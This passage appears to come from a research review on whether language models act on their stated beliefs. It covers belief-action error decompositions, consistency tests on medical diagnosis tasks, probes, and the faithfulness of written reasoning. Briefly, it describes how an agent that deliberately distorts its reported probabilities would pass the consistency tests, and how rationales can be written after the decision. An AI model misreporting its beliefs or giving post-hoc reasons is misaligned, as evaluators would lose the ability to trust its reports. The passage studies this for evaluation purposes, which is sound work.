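The trained agents did better mainly because they took more steps before answering. They did not choose more informative steps, and across all turns their belief lists matched the posterior more often on some tasks and less often on others. In the games they had trained on, their accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Sin and colleagues attribute a gain of 26.7 points to answering with more evidence and a loss of 8.5 points to being less accurate with the same amount of evidence.

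Many of the original models' premature answers were belief errors, in which the agent ruled out possibilities too soon and then acted consistently with its mistake. In the games with cups and other objects on a table, the belief line already named a single answer in 38% to 72% of premature cases. To separate belief errors from failures to act on beliefs, Sin and colleagues combined the original agent's beliefs with the trained agent's habits of answering, then did the reverse, and averaged the two results. By this calculation, learning to act on the belief line accounted for 53% to 83% of the reduction in premature answers in these games, and for nearly all of it in the picture puzzles.

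They also tried rewarding one of the models only for the accuracy of its belief line, but this did not teach it when to act. In the games it had trained on, its accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model with a belief line. In the kitchens, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.7%.

In Minesweeper, however, an agent can reach a position where its moves no longer reveal anything useful, and the best response to an uncertain belief is then to guess rather than wait. The trained agents had not learned this. They ended 19% of the episodes in the training games without an answer, compared with 7% for the original models. Almost all of the trained agents' unanswered episodes were in Minesweeper. They also trusted their own belief line too much when the evidence was insufficient. Once they had stated a single answer there, they gave that answer about as often as when the evidence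 was sufficient.

### Good decisions from bad estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached the opposite diagnosis in an experiment where the hidden state was the model's own ability. They offered language models a series of nine contracts, each for a programming task. Before attempting a task, the model stated its probability of success and decided whether to accept the contract. A model that accepted earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't.

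To maximize expected profit, a model should accept a contract if its probability of success is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn $0.50 a contract.

All the models overestimated their chances of success, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. They lost money mainly by accepting work they wrongly expected to complete, so following their estimates more strictly would not have helped much.

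Experience helped some models more than others. By the ninth contract, a model could see the results of every contract it had accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But its average estimate fell only slightly, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

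Whether Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were rational given its beliefs depends on whether "rational" allows for a dislike of losses or means maximizing expected dollars. Barkan and colleagues used each model's decisions to estimate how much it disliked losses, then found that its choices were consistent with that attitude to risk. Suppose a model treats losing $1 as three times as bad as gaining $1 is good, and is offered a task that gains $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. It should accept only if its probability of success is above 0.75, so stating 0.7 and declining is consistent. But if the goal is to maximize expected dollars, the best response to 0.7 is to accept.

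The two definitions explain the same good result differently. Suppose the true probability in this example is 0.4. Accepting would lose $0.20 on average, and declining loses nothing. By the dollar definition, the model has a belief error of $0.20 and an action error of minus $0.20, so its caution exactly cancels its overconfidence. By the other definition, the model is cautious but acts on an inaccurate belief. The estimate is wrong under both definitions, so the choice between them does not undermine Barkan and colleagues' main finding, but it does affect how much of Claude Sonnet 3.5's improvement one attributes to better decisions.

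More information about a task did not reliably correct the estimates either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of a long programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked.

### Why the main error differs between tasks

The models Barkan and colleagues tested mostly had inaccurate beliefs, while those Sobotka and colleagues tested mostly made poor use of accurate ones. Differences between the tasks could explain much of this contrast.

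In many matrix games, no belief about the opponent could change the best action. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' example prompts, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 depending on the opponent's move, while A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because they drew the payoffs at random, about half of their two-action games have a best action of this kind. Any loss in those games must be an action error rather than the result of a wrong belief. In the contract experiment, by contrast, success and failure have equal stakes and the models can solve half the tasks, so raising an estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 turns a contract the model should decline into one it should accept.

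The tasks also differ in whether forming a belief or acting on it is harder. In the matrix games, a model can estimate a fixed opponent's strategy mostly by counting past moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple linear predictor using the game record did this almost as well as their probe. To choose a move, the model must then calculate the average payoff of each action. In the contract experiment, forming the belief is harder because a model has little evidence about its own ability, but once it has an estimate, it only needs to compare it with a threshold. STOCKTAKE is more like the matrix games, since recognising a blocked port is much easier than planning several weeks of orders around it.

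Adding actions makes the choice harder even if the belief is no harder to form. With a third action, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of improvable choices more than tripled. If the model had picked at random in a fixed share of games, the rate would have risen by only a third, because a random pick is wrong half the time with two actions and two-thirds of the time with three.

The studies also differ in how much the model can write before it acts. The open models in Sobotka and colleagues' study had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the payoffs. In the contract experiment, models stated an estimate as well as a decision. In Fan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did far better when it first wrote down a prediction. But writing first is not always enough. In Schmied and colleagues' study, Gemma wrote out the right calculation and then usually pressed a different button.

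To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to change one part of a task at a time, for example by keeping the evidence about a port fixed and changing the price of air freight, which changes the best order but not the correct belief. Sobotka and colleagues instead made the opponent's type harder to infer. In the hardest version, beliefs about the type were least accurate, yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easiest version. The prompts in the easier versions also said more about the opponent's possible strategies, and this extra text may have misled the model. The model may also have chosen its action directly from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without using a belief about the opponent's type.

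## Testing consistency without knowing what the agent wants

A best response depends on the payoffs. In laboratory games the experimenter sets them, but in many real tasks nobody has written down what the agent is trying to achieve.

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of an infection at 20% and prescribes treatment. If a missed infection is exactly as bad as an unnecessary treatment, this is a mistake, because the patient is probably healthy. If a missed infection is four times as bad, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and treating has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the doctor should start treating at 20%. An evaluator who assumed the two errors were equally bad would record an action error for every treated patient whose probability of infection was between 20% and 50%, even though the doctor applied one sensible rule throughout.

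More generally, if missing a case is r times as bad as treating needlessly, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + r). Any probability above zero justifies treatment if r is large enough. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a single decision whether the doctor misused the probability or had an objective the evaluator didn't consider. Economists call this an identification problem, because two explanations predict the same data.

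Several decisions together are more informative than one. If the doctor treats at 20% and at 80% but not at 50%, no value of r explains all three choices.

### Two tests that assume no objective

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into two tests for language models. For each case, they ask the model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. They also need to know the truth about each case.

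The tests apply to agents that are roughly rational. Write b(θ) for the agent's belief that the state is θ, and u(a, θ) for how much it values action a in that state. The agent takes action a with probability qₐ, and it chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σₐ qₐ Σ_θ b(θ)u(a, θ) − C(q).

C is a strictly convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others, so the agent can choose somewhat randomly or tend to stick to a default. Without C, the agent would always take the action with the highest expected value.

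The main restriction is that u depends only on the action and the true state. If it could depend on every detail of the case, any behaviour would count as rational, because the evaluator could always suppose that the agent liked whatever it did for each patient.

The sufficiency test checks whether the action carries information about the truth that the stated belief leaves out. Formally, the action and the state must be independent once the belief is known:

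Pr(a | θ, b) = Pr(a | b).

This follows from the formula for the agent's choice, where the details of a case affect the choice only through b. So two patients with the same b have the same chance of treatment, even if only one is ill.

Take 100 patients for whom a model states a probability of 0.3. Suppose 30 of them are ill, and the model treats 50.

| | Ill among the 50 treated | Ill among the 50 untreated |
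|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency holds | 15 | 15 |
| Sufficiency fails | 25 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the model's decisions separate the ill from the healthy much better than its reports do, since it reported 0.3 for everyone. A fear of missed cases can't explain this, because it would lead the model to treat more of the 100 patients but not to pick out the ones who are ill. The stated probability also doesn't have to be accurate to pass the test. If 60 of the 100 were ill, with 30 in each group, the report of 0.3 would pass despite being far too low.

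The monotonicity test checks whether choices respond to the stated belief in a consistent direction. For a patient who is either ill or healthy, let dₐ = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), which is how much more action a is worth if the patient is ill. Whenever the stated probability of illness rises from p to p′, the choices must satisfy

Σₐ qₐ(p)dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′)dₐ,

and the inequality must be strict if the choice probabilities have changed.

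With two actions, this means the share of patients treated must keep moving in one direction as the stated probability rises. A model passes if it treats 10% of patients at a stated probability of 0.2, 40% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, but fails if it treats 10%, 70% and 40% at those probabilities.

With three actions, the values of d matter, and the evaluator doesn't know them. Suppose the actions are "healthy", "defer" and "ill", with d equal to 0, 0.4 and 1. If the model's choice shares go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 as the stated probability rises, the sum of each share multiplied by its d increases from 0.18 to 0.46. A program searches for values of d that make this sum rise at every step, and the model fails only if there are none.

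### What passing proves

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. If a model's reports and decisions satisfy both conditions, then some roughly rational agent that held the stated beliefs would have produced exactly the same data. (For this result, C must be convex, but need not be strictly convex.) In that case, no other test on the same data could reject the stated beliefs without assuming something about what the agent wants. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes such "if and only if" theorems a good basis for evaluating language models, whereas most existing benchmarks check only selected properties of rational behaviour.

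Passing is still weak evidence about what the model believes or wants. A doctor who always treated the healthy and turned away the ill would pass, since the tests allow any objective. An agent that stated random probabilities and acted at random would also pass. Its actions contain no information about the patients, and it chooses each action at the same rate whatever probability it states, so the sum never falls. Ruling out this agent requires evidence that the sum strictly rises.

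The tests also can't rule out deliberate misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent halves every probability before reporting it, so that a belief of 0.4 becomes a report of 0.2. Doubling the report recovers the belief, so the action adds no information and sufficiency holds. The reports also rise whenever the beliefs do, so monotonicity holds. If the agent treats when its belief exceeds 0.2, the evaluator will see a threshold of 0.1 and conclude that the agent considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is four.

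Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that they are too low, but an honest agent that underestimated every risk would produce the same data. A cruder deception is easier to catch, because an agent that reported 0.1 for everyone but treated mainly the ill would fail the sufficiency test.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four medical diagnosis tasks. Two used real records, for structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models built by a paediatrics expert, for fever and colic in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model. Each language model received 200 patient descriptions per task and was given each description five times. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The decision prompt did not mention how harmful errors would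 be.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The test statistic was conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the truth once the stated probability is known. It is zero if sufficiency holds, and all 16 confidence intervals were above zero.

To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's action as a second input. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions, averaged over the four tasks.

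| Model | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That is a fair description of the average, but on the heart disease task the reduction was 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

The prediction results are also less uniform than the 16 rejections, with only 8 of the 16 confidence intervals entirely above zero. The repeated questions may be one reason. The prediction test kept all five answers about a patient together, so the program could not learn a patient's condition from one answer and reuse it on another. Yamin and colleagues describe this precaution only for the prediction test. The mutual information estimate compares each answer with its three nearest neighbours, and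 if these include other answers about the same patient, the estimate could be too high.

Noise in the reports could also make an honest model fail. When the models were asked the same question repeatedly, the probabilities they gave varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose a model has a settled and correct belief that the probability of illness is 0.2 for one group of patients and 0.4 for another, and it treats only the second group. If its reports vary by 0.1, it will sometimes report 0.3 for patients in both groups. Among the patients for whom it reports 0.3, 40% of those treated will be ill, compared with 20% of those untreated. The action adds information only because a single report measures the belief imprecisely.

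Yamin and colleagues checked whether poor calibration explained the failures. They adjusted the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies while preserving their order. Sufficiency still failed in every combination, and the estimated violation grew in 15 of the 16. This is expected because relabelling the reports can't add information, and the adjustment can lose some by merging neighbouring values.

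The models did better on monotonicity. The sum rose strictly in 9 of the 16 combinations, and 6 more were compatible with a sum that never fell. The one clear violation, by Llama on the fever task, was slight. On the diabetes task, no model showed a clear strict rise.

Yamin and colleagues also asked for the same probabilities after telling the models that they would grade the answers by squared error, a proper scoring rule. Llama's answers changed by about 0.22, more than twice as much as they varied when the prompt stayed the same. The other models' answers changed by about as much as they varied under an unchanged prompt.

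### One belief inferred from sixteen answers

If a single report is noisy, an evaluator can combine several. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each case and tested whether one number per case could account for all the answers. Wilder also co-authored the diagnosis study.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In a medical task, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
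- In Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles, it reads part of a transcript and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf.
- In a forecasting task, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

Three of the 16 questions asked for the event's likelihood as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

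The statistical model assigns each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decision j, the log-odds of a "yes" are

αⱼ + βⱼ log(z/(1 − z)),

with βⱼ above zero, so that a "yes" always becomes more likely as z rises. The threshold is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the threshold is 0.2, and the chance of a "yes" is 16% at z = 0.1 and 88% at z = 0.4. The stated probability fixes the scale, because the model assumes that it equals z on average.

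To test the idea, they hid all 13 decisions for new cases, estimated z from the three likelihood answers, and predicted the decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. Their main measure is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases to which a language model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored from about 0.8 to 0.95, while weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

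For the best models, a single numerical report recovered over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers together gave. If guessing scored 0.50 and the other answers scored 0.90, the report alone would score at least 0.86. For weak models it recovered much less.

These results make the 16 failures of sufficiency look less serious. When Smolin and Wilder repeated a version of that test with their estimate of z in place of a single report, the most capable models' decisions added little further information about the truth. The comparison is not exact because the tasks and models were different. Their estimate of z also drew on the decision they were testing, which would hide part of any violation.

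Successful predictions don't show that z is a probability in any deeper sense. A model that counted a patient's risk factors and used the count to answer every question would be just as predictable. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. z can also be consistent across answers and still be wrong about the patient in all of them.

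### The same choice framed three ways

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For a threshold of 20%, the three versions were:

- a cut-off, in which the model should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- error costs, in which a missed case is four times as costly as a needless screening;
- a bet, in which the model gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not.

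An agent that maximizes expected value would switch at the same probability in all three. The other sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, switched decisions close to the instructed thresholds in every version. The small Gemma 3 4B and the mid-sized Qwen3 32B did not, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

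Suppose a model states that an event has a 60% probability, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so declining it is inconsistent with maximizing expected value. But if the model reliably accepts such bets above 70% and declines them below, its stated belief still predicts what it will do. The model may dislike risk, or it may be bad at turning beliefs into bets. The bets alone don't distinguish these explanations, although a dislike of risk would not explain why a model failed to follow a cut-off stated in the prompt.

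### Beliefs that change with the reasoning

Asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations prevents one answer from influencing the other, but a model that reasons before it answers may reason differently in each one and reach different conclusions.

Smolin and Wilder measured this with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. In a typical case, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage the model had written.

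They next asked all 16 questions after each passage. Answers that followed one passage usually predicted other answers after the same passage better than they predicted answers after a different one. The difference was sometimes large, but even answers from a different passage had some predictive value. A belief therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the particular run. An evaluator who takes the belief from one run and the action from another will find some inconsistency even if the agent acts on its own conclusions in every run. STOCKTAKE avoids this problem because the agent submits its rationale and order together.

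### Bets against stated confidence

The strongest evidence of contradiction between beliefs and actions comes from an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025). They tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They first obtained each model's probability for an event. Separately, they showed it a market price and had it bet up to $100 on either side. The prompt specified which utility function to maximize, so the objective was known.

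If a model believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and the market price implies 0.45, it should bet on "yes". The models bet on the side their stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often did so less than half the time. When the event was a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the correct side, so difficulty with the betting rules doesn't seem to be the reason.

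When Pal and colleagues changed the utility function, the models mostly kept betting on the same side, with a correlation of around 90%. The bets were therefore not random, and something other than the earlier stated probability was guiding them.

One possible explanation is the market price, which the models had not seen when they first stated a belief. A sensible forecaster might treat a price of 0.45 as evidence and lower its estimate from 0.7 to 0.55. That is still above the price, so moving towards the market can explain a smaller bet on "yes" but not a bet on "no". A new estimate could explain a bet on "no", because the betting prompt told the model to form its own probability before choosing. The prompt for one utility function also contained a worked example that ended in a bet on "yes", which may have influenced the choice.

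Smolin and Wilder's results support a milder interpretation of such findings. Runs of the same model can reach different beliefs, and weaker models apply different thresholds to bets than to other decisions. Since Pal and colleagues required a bet, a model with a shifted threshold might bet in the opposite direction from the one its belief and the market price imply. Contradictions were much rarer among the most capable models Smolin and Wilder tested. But their study included none of Pal and colleagues' seven models, and its bets had no market price, so the improvement may come partly from easier questions.

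Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments that don't depend on a particular threshold. In one, the model could answer a trivia question or use a search tool that it was told to use only if unsure. No specific confidence level counts as "unsure", so they scored the model from −1 to 1 on whether it searched less often as its confidence rose. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to zero. In the other experiment, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o tended to defend the answers it was confident in and give up the others, with a score of 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

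Well-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent, but seven models are too few to establish much about that relationship. Pal and colleagues suspect that flawed elicitation and unstable behaviour both contribute to the gap.

### What a benchmark designer gains

These tests and reference policies require different information and answer different questions.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it provides |
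|---|---|---|
| Fair oracle | The objective and the probabilities behind the task | The size of the avoidable loss |
| Belief-conditioned reference | The objective, precise stated beliefs and a way to estimate expected costs | The size of the action error |
| Sufficiency | Stated beliefs, actions and the truth for many cases | Whether the reports leave out information that the actions reveal |
| Monotonicity | Stated beliefs and actions for many cases | Whether choices follow the reports in a consistent direction |
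| Inferred belief | Many answers about each case | How well one belief predicts the answers |

The consistency tests are most useful where nobody can quantify how bad an error is, as in much of medicine. They can't show how bad a mistake was or which decision was wrong, and a model can pass them with beliefs far from the posterior.

If the objective is known, a reference policy is more informative. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells models the penalty for a wrong answer and lets them abstain. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The models' stated confidence was often useful, but they kept answering when penalties were high and lost far more than a policy that abstained based on that confidence. Because the penalty was explicit, this loss could be attributed to the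 models' decisions.

A middle option is to estimate the agent's objective. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a follow-up to the diagnosis study, asks models for diagnoses with and without stated losses for each kind of error. Andrews describes it as estimating the models' utility functions from their choices and examining how to steer the models towards a user's objective. The problem with the agent that halves its reports also applies to these estimates, because a distorted belief looks like an unusual preference.

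Andrews describes a test that uses no stated beliefs. The model divides a budget between claims that pay out in different states, such as rain or dry weather, at several sets of prices. Suppose it buys more rain claims than dry claims when rain claims cost twice as much, and more dry claims than rain claims when the prices are reversed. If the model doesn't seek risk, the first purchase implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies that dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief explains both. Andrews found no published study that had run such a test on a language model.

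STOCKTAKE gives the agent an explicit objective, so its designers don't need these tests to allow for unusual preferences. But before feeding an agent's stated probabilities to a planner, they could use the sufficiency test to check whether those probabilities reflect what the agent seems to know. They would have to account for stock levels, which affect the value of an order. Suppose an agent puts the probability of a blocked port at 0.6 whether its shelves are full or empty, but flies goods in only when they are empty. If blockages tend to empty the shelves, the agent's orders will help predict whether the port is blocked, even though it isn't using any unstated knowledge of the port. Comparing only weeks with similar stock would remove most of this effect.

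## Whether the written belief drives the action, and whether asking changes it

Giving an agent's stated probabilities to a planner measures action error only if the agent was acting on those probabilities and would have acted the same way if nobody had asked for them. Either condition can fail while the other holds. One agent may accurately report the belief it acts on, but have worked it out only because the order form required it. Another may never use the probabilities it writes down, and so order exactly as it would have without being asked.

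### Why a rationale may not give the real reason

As well as leaving things out, a rationale can give a reason that the agent found only after deciding how much to order. Language models write one word after another, so if the quantity comes before the rationale in the reply, the rationale can't have influenced it. (Any reasoning the model did before replying could have influenced both.)

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether models' reasoning is faithful. When a prompt contains a hint about the answer, models often use the hint without mentioning it. They also often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If that holds for supply chains, an agent's calculations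 of when its delayed units will arrive are probably better evidence of what drove its order than its remark that the port is blocked, because it could recognise the blockage without writing anything down.

### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues looked inside a model to compare its beliefs with its actions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a 9×9 grid to reach a goal, collecting a key to unlock a door on the way. Before each move, it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. Because the model could see everything on the grid, a wrong belief would be a misreading of the map, whereas an agent in STOCKTAKE has to infer events it can't see.

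The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 episodes. Probes estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations. Okcu and colleagues then inferred how much the model valued each state from its moves, using inverse reinforcement learning. If the model tends to step towards the key, for example, the fitted values will be higher for cells near the key. They then calculated the belief-action gap, which is the expected value a move gives up under the decoded belief. They did this both for moves the model made after reasoning and for moves it made when forced to answer at once.

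| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs. The decoded beliefs became vaguer after reasoning. On new states, the probe's best guess was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The model could still see the grid, so it had probably not lost track of its position. The second probe reads the activations at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to name a direction and may represent its position less clearly.

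The values are fitted to the model's own moves, so the gap can't show that a move was bad for the task. If the model habitually turned away from the door, the fitted values would be higher for cells away from the door, and turning away would look consistent with its beliefs. The values also fit the moves poorly. On new states they predicted 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the moves after reasoning, while random guessing would get 25%. If the fitted values missed some of the model's preferences, even perfectly consistent moves would show a gap. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect the better fit after reasoning.

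A vaguer belief can also lower the gap by itself. If the decoded belief assigns all its probability to the goal being on the right, a move to the left has a large gap. If it splits the probability evenly between right and left, the two moves have the same expected value, and moving left may have no gap. The regret split gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The gap fell by 0.199, of which 0.099 came from a fall in expected regret and 0.100 from a rise in the value of information. A vaguer belief tends to produce such a rise. In the 762 decisions whose states the probes had not seen in training, the gap fell by 0.117 but expected regret fell by only 0.030.

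A comparison with a planner gives better evidence that the model had information it didn't use. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the same activations twice, first using the model's own moves and then the best moves. On the test data, the first fit predicted 45.4% of the model's moves, while the second predicted 96.0% of the best moves. The activations therefore held most of the information needed to choose well.

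### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move immediately. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and in the median decision it settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning announced the move, and the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. An evaluator who reads only the end of the reasoning may therefore be reading an account of a choice the model has already made.

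Changes in the preferred move seldom came with changes in the reported state of the grid. At some of the stopping points, Okcu and colleagues separately asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to the left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. Those 66 look like action errors, although a model can answer all six questions correctly and still have the wrong idea of the route.

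The written reasoning influenced the move. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct also often changed its preferred move. This happened every time when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

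These experiments show that text can drive the action, but they don't show that stated beliefs do, because the added sentence recommended a move. A researcher could test this by inserting a false statement that a wall blocks the way and checking whether the model goes around it.

### Information that never reaches the answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied what small Llama and Qwen models do when part of their working is wrong. They took arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with an incorrect one. A probe could distinguish the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, scoring the altered problem higher in about 98% or more of random pairs of one altered and one original. But it was no better than chance at predicting which altered problems would lead to a wrong final answer.

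The models' own text was even less informative. The four configurations without extended reasoning never expressed doubt unless prompted to. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models gave only two values, with about the same error rate at each. Asking for the score didn't improve their accuracy either.

Goel and colleagues claim only that the models' activations contain information about the errors. The models may never use that information, so the result doesn't show that they knew about the errors and kept quiet. When the researchers had the model redo the altered step, the probe detected an error much less often, but accuracy didn't improve to match. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so in most cases there was no correct answer for the planted error to spoil.

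Sobotka and colleagues found that the internal beliefs read by probes were usually more accurate than the beliefs models stated, but Okcu and colleagues saw the opposite in a small comparison. In 15 grid states, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported whether each neighbouring cell was blocked, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Neither result shows which belief drove the action, because a question may lead the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved, and a probe may find information that played no part in the move. A more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes with it.

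### Whether the question changes the action

Economists have found that asking people to state their beliefs can change how they act. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), Rachel Croson had participants play two games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by not cooperating. Participants who first had to predict what the others would do cooperated less than those who only played, probably because the question drew their attention to the others' incentives. An agent that has to state a belief before every order could likewise become more calculating than the one a business would use.

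Rewarding both the belief and the action can also give players a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a player takes a risk that pays off only if a partner cooperates, and also earns money for an accurate prediction. A cautious player can predict less cooperation than they expect, so that they still earn something if the gamble fails. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and colleagues tested for this kind of hedging in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2010). Hedging wasn't a major problem unless the opportunity was obvious and the incentive was strong, in which case many people hedged. Experimenters can remove the incentive by paying for either the prediction or the action, chosen at random.

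An AI agent that maximises its average total score has no reason to hedge, because hedging reduces risk without raising the average. But rewards for beliefs can distort its actions in other ways. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, point out that an agent rewarded for its belief at every step during training could earn more reward by taking longer to finish the task. They therefore trained beliefs as a separate exercise.

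Lidayan and colleagues also tested directly whether writing down beliefs affects results. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models on six tasks, including Mastermind, Twenty Questions and a customer service problem. In both versions of the test, the model chose each action with the full record of the episode, but in one it also had to write out its beliefs before acting. Writing beliefs rarely raised the success rate and sometimes lowered it substantially. With only 40 episodes per task, each success rate has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

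In other studies, writing a belief raised the accuracy of Sin and colleagues' untrained models by a few points, and GPT-4 chose better in Fan and colleagues' game after predicting its opponent's move. The effect evidently varies with the model and the task, so a benchmark designer can't assume it is small, but could measure it by running some episodes without the question. STOCKTAKE requires a rationale for every order, so we don't know what the four models would have spent if they hadn't had to write one.

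### Asking the acting agent or a copy

| Where the evaluator asks | Could the question change the graded action? | Whose belief the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own record, before it acts | Yes | The acting agent's, though the question may have prompted it |
| In the agent's own record, after it acts | Only later actions | The acting agent's, though it may be justifying what it did |
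| In a copy of the record, which the software then discards | No | A copy's, which may reason differently |
| In a new conversation that contains only the facts | No | A separate instance's, which starts its reasoning afresh |

Asking a copy of the agent about its beliefs seems the best compromise because it leaves the original undisturbed, but the copy may lack the original's reasoning. Agent software often keeps the actions and observations but drops the reasoning between them, as in Lidayan and colleagues' tests. The copy then has to reason again, and Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment showed that a model can reach a different belief each time it does.

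A single answer may also be unrepresentative. Okcu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b whether the key was in a neighbouring cell. The answer was right 67.4% of the time when the model used its most likely wording at each step, and 97.0% of the time when they took the most common of ten sampled answers.

Beliefs can also change during a task. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes how to check for this by asking a model the same question before and after a task. The model chooses between two opposing statements or rates its agreement from 0 to 100, and a separate test measures whether its behaviour has changed too. An evaluator who asked for beliefs only at the start of a 26-week episode could use this method to find out how long the answers stayed valid.

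### When the written belief becomes the agent's memory

Another solution is to make the agent depend on what it writes. In Lidayan and colleagues' main design, the agent writes a belief and the software removes the history. The agent chooses its next action using only the task instructions and that belief. It then updates the belief using only the old belief, the action and the result. In a word-guessing game, the belief might list the letters the agent has ruled out and the positions it has confirmed.

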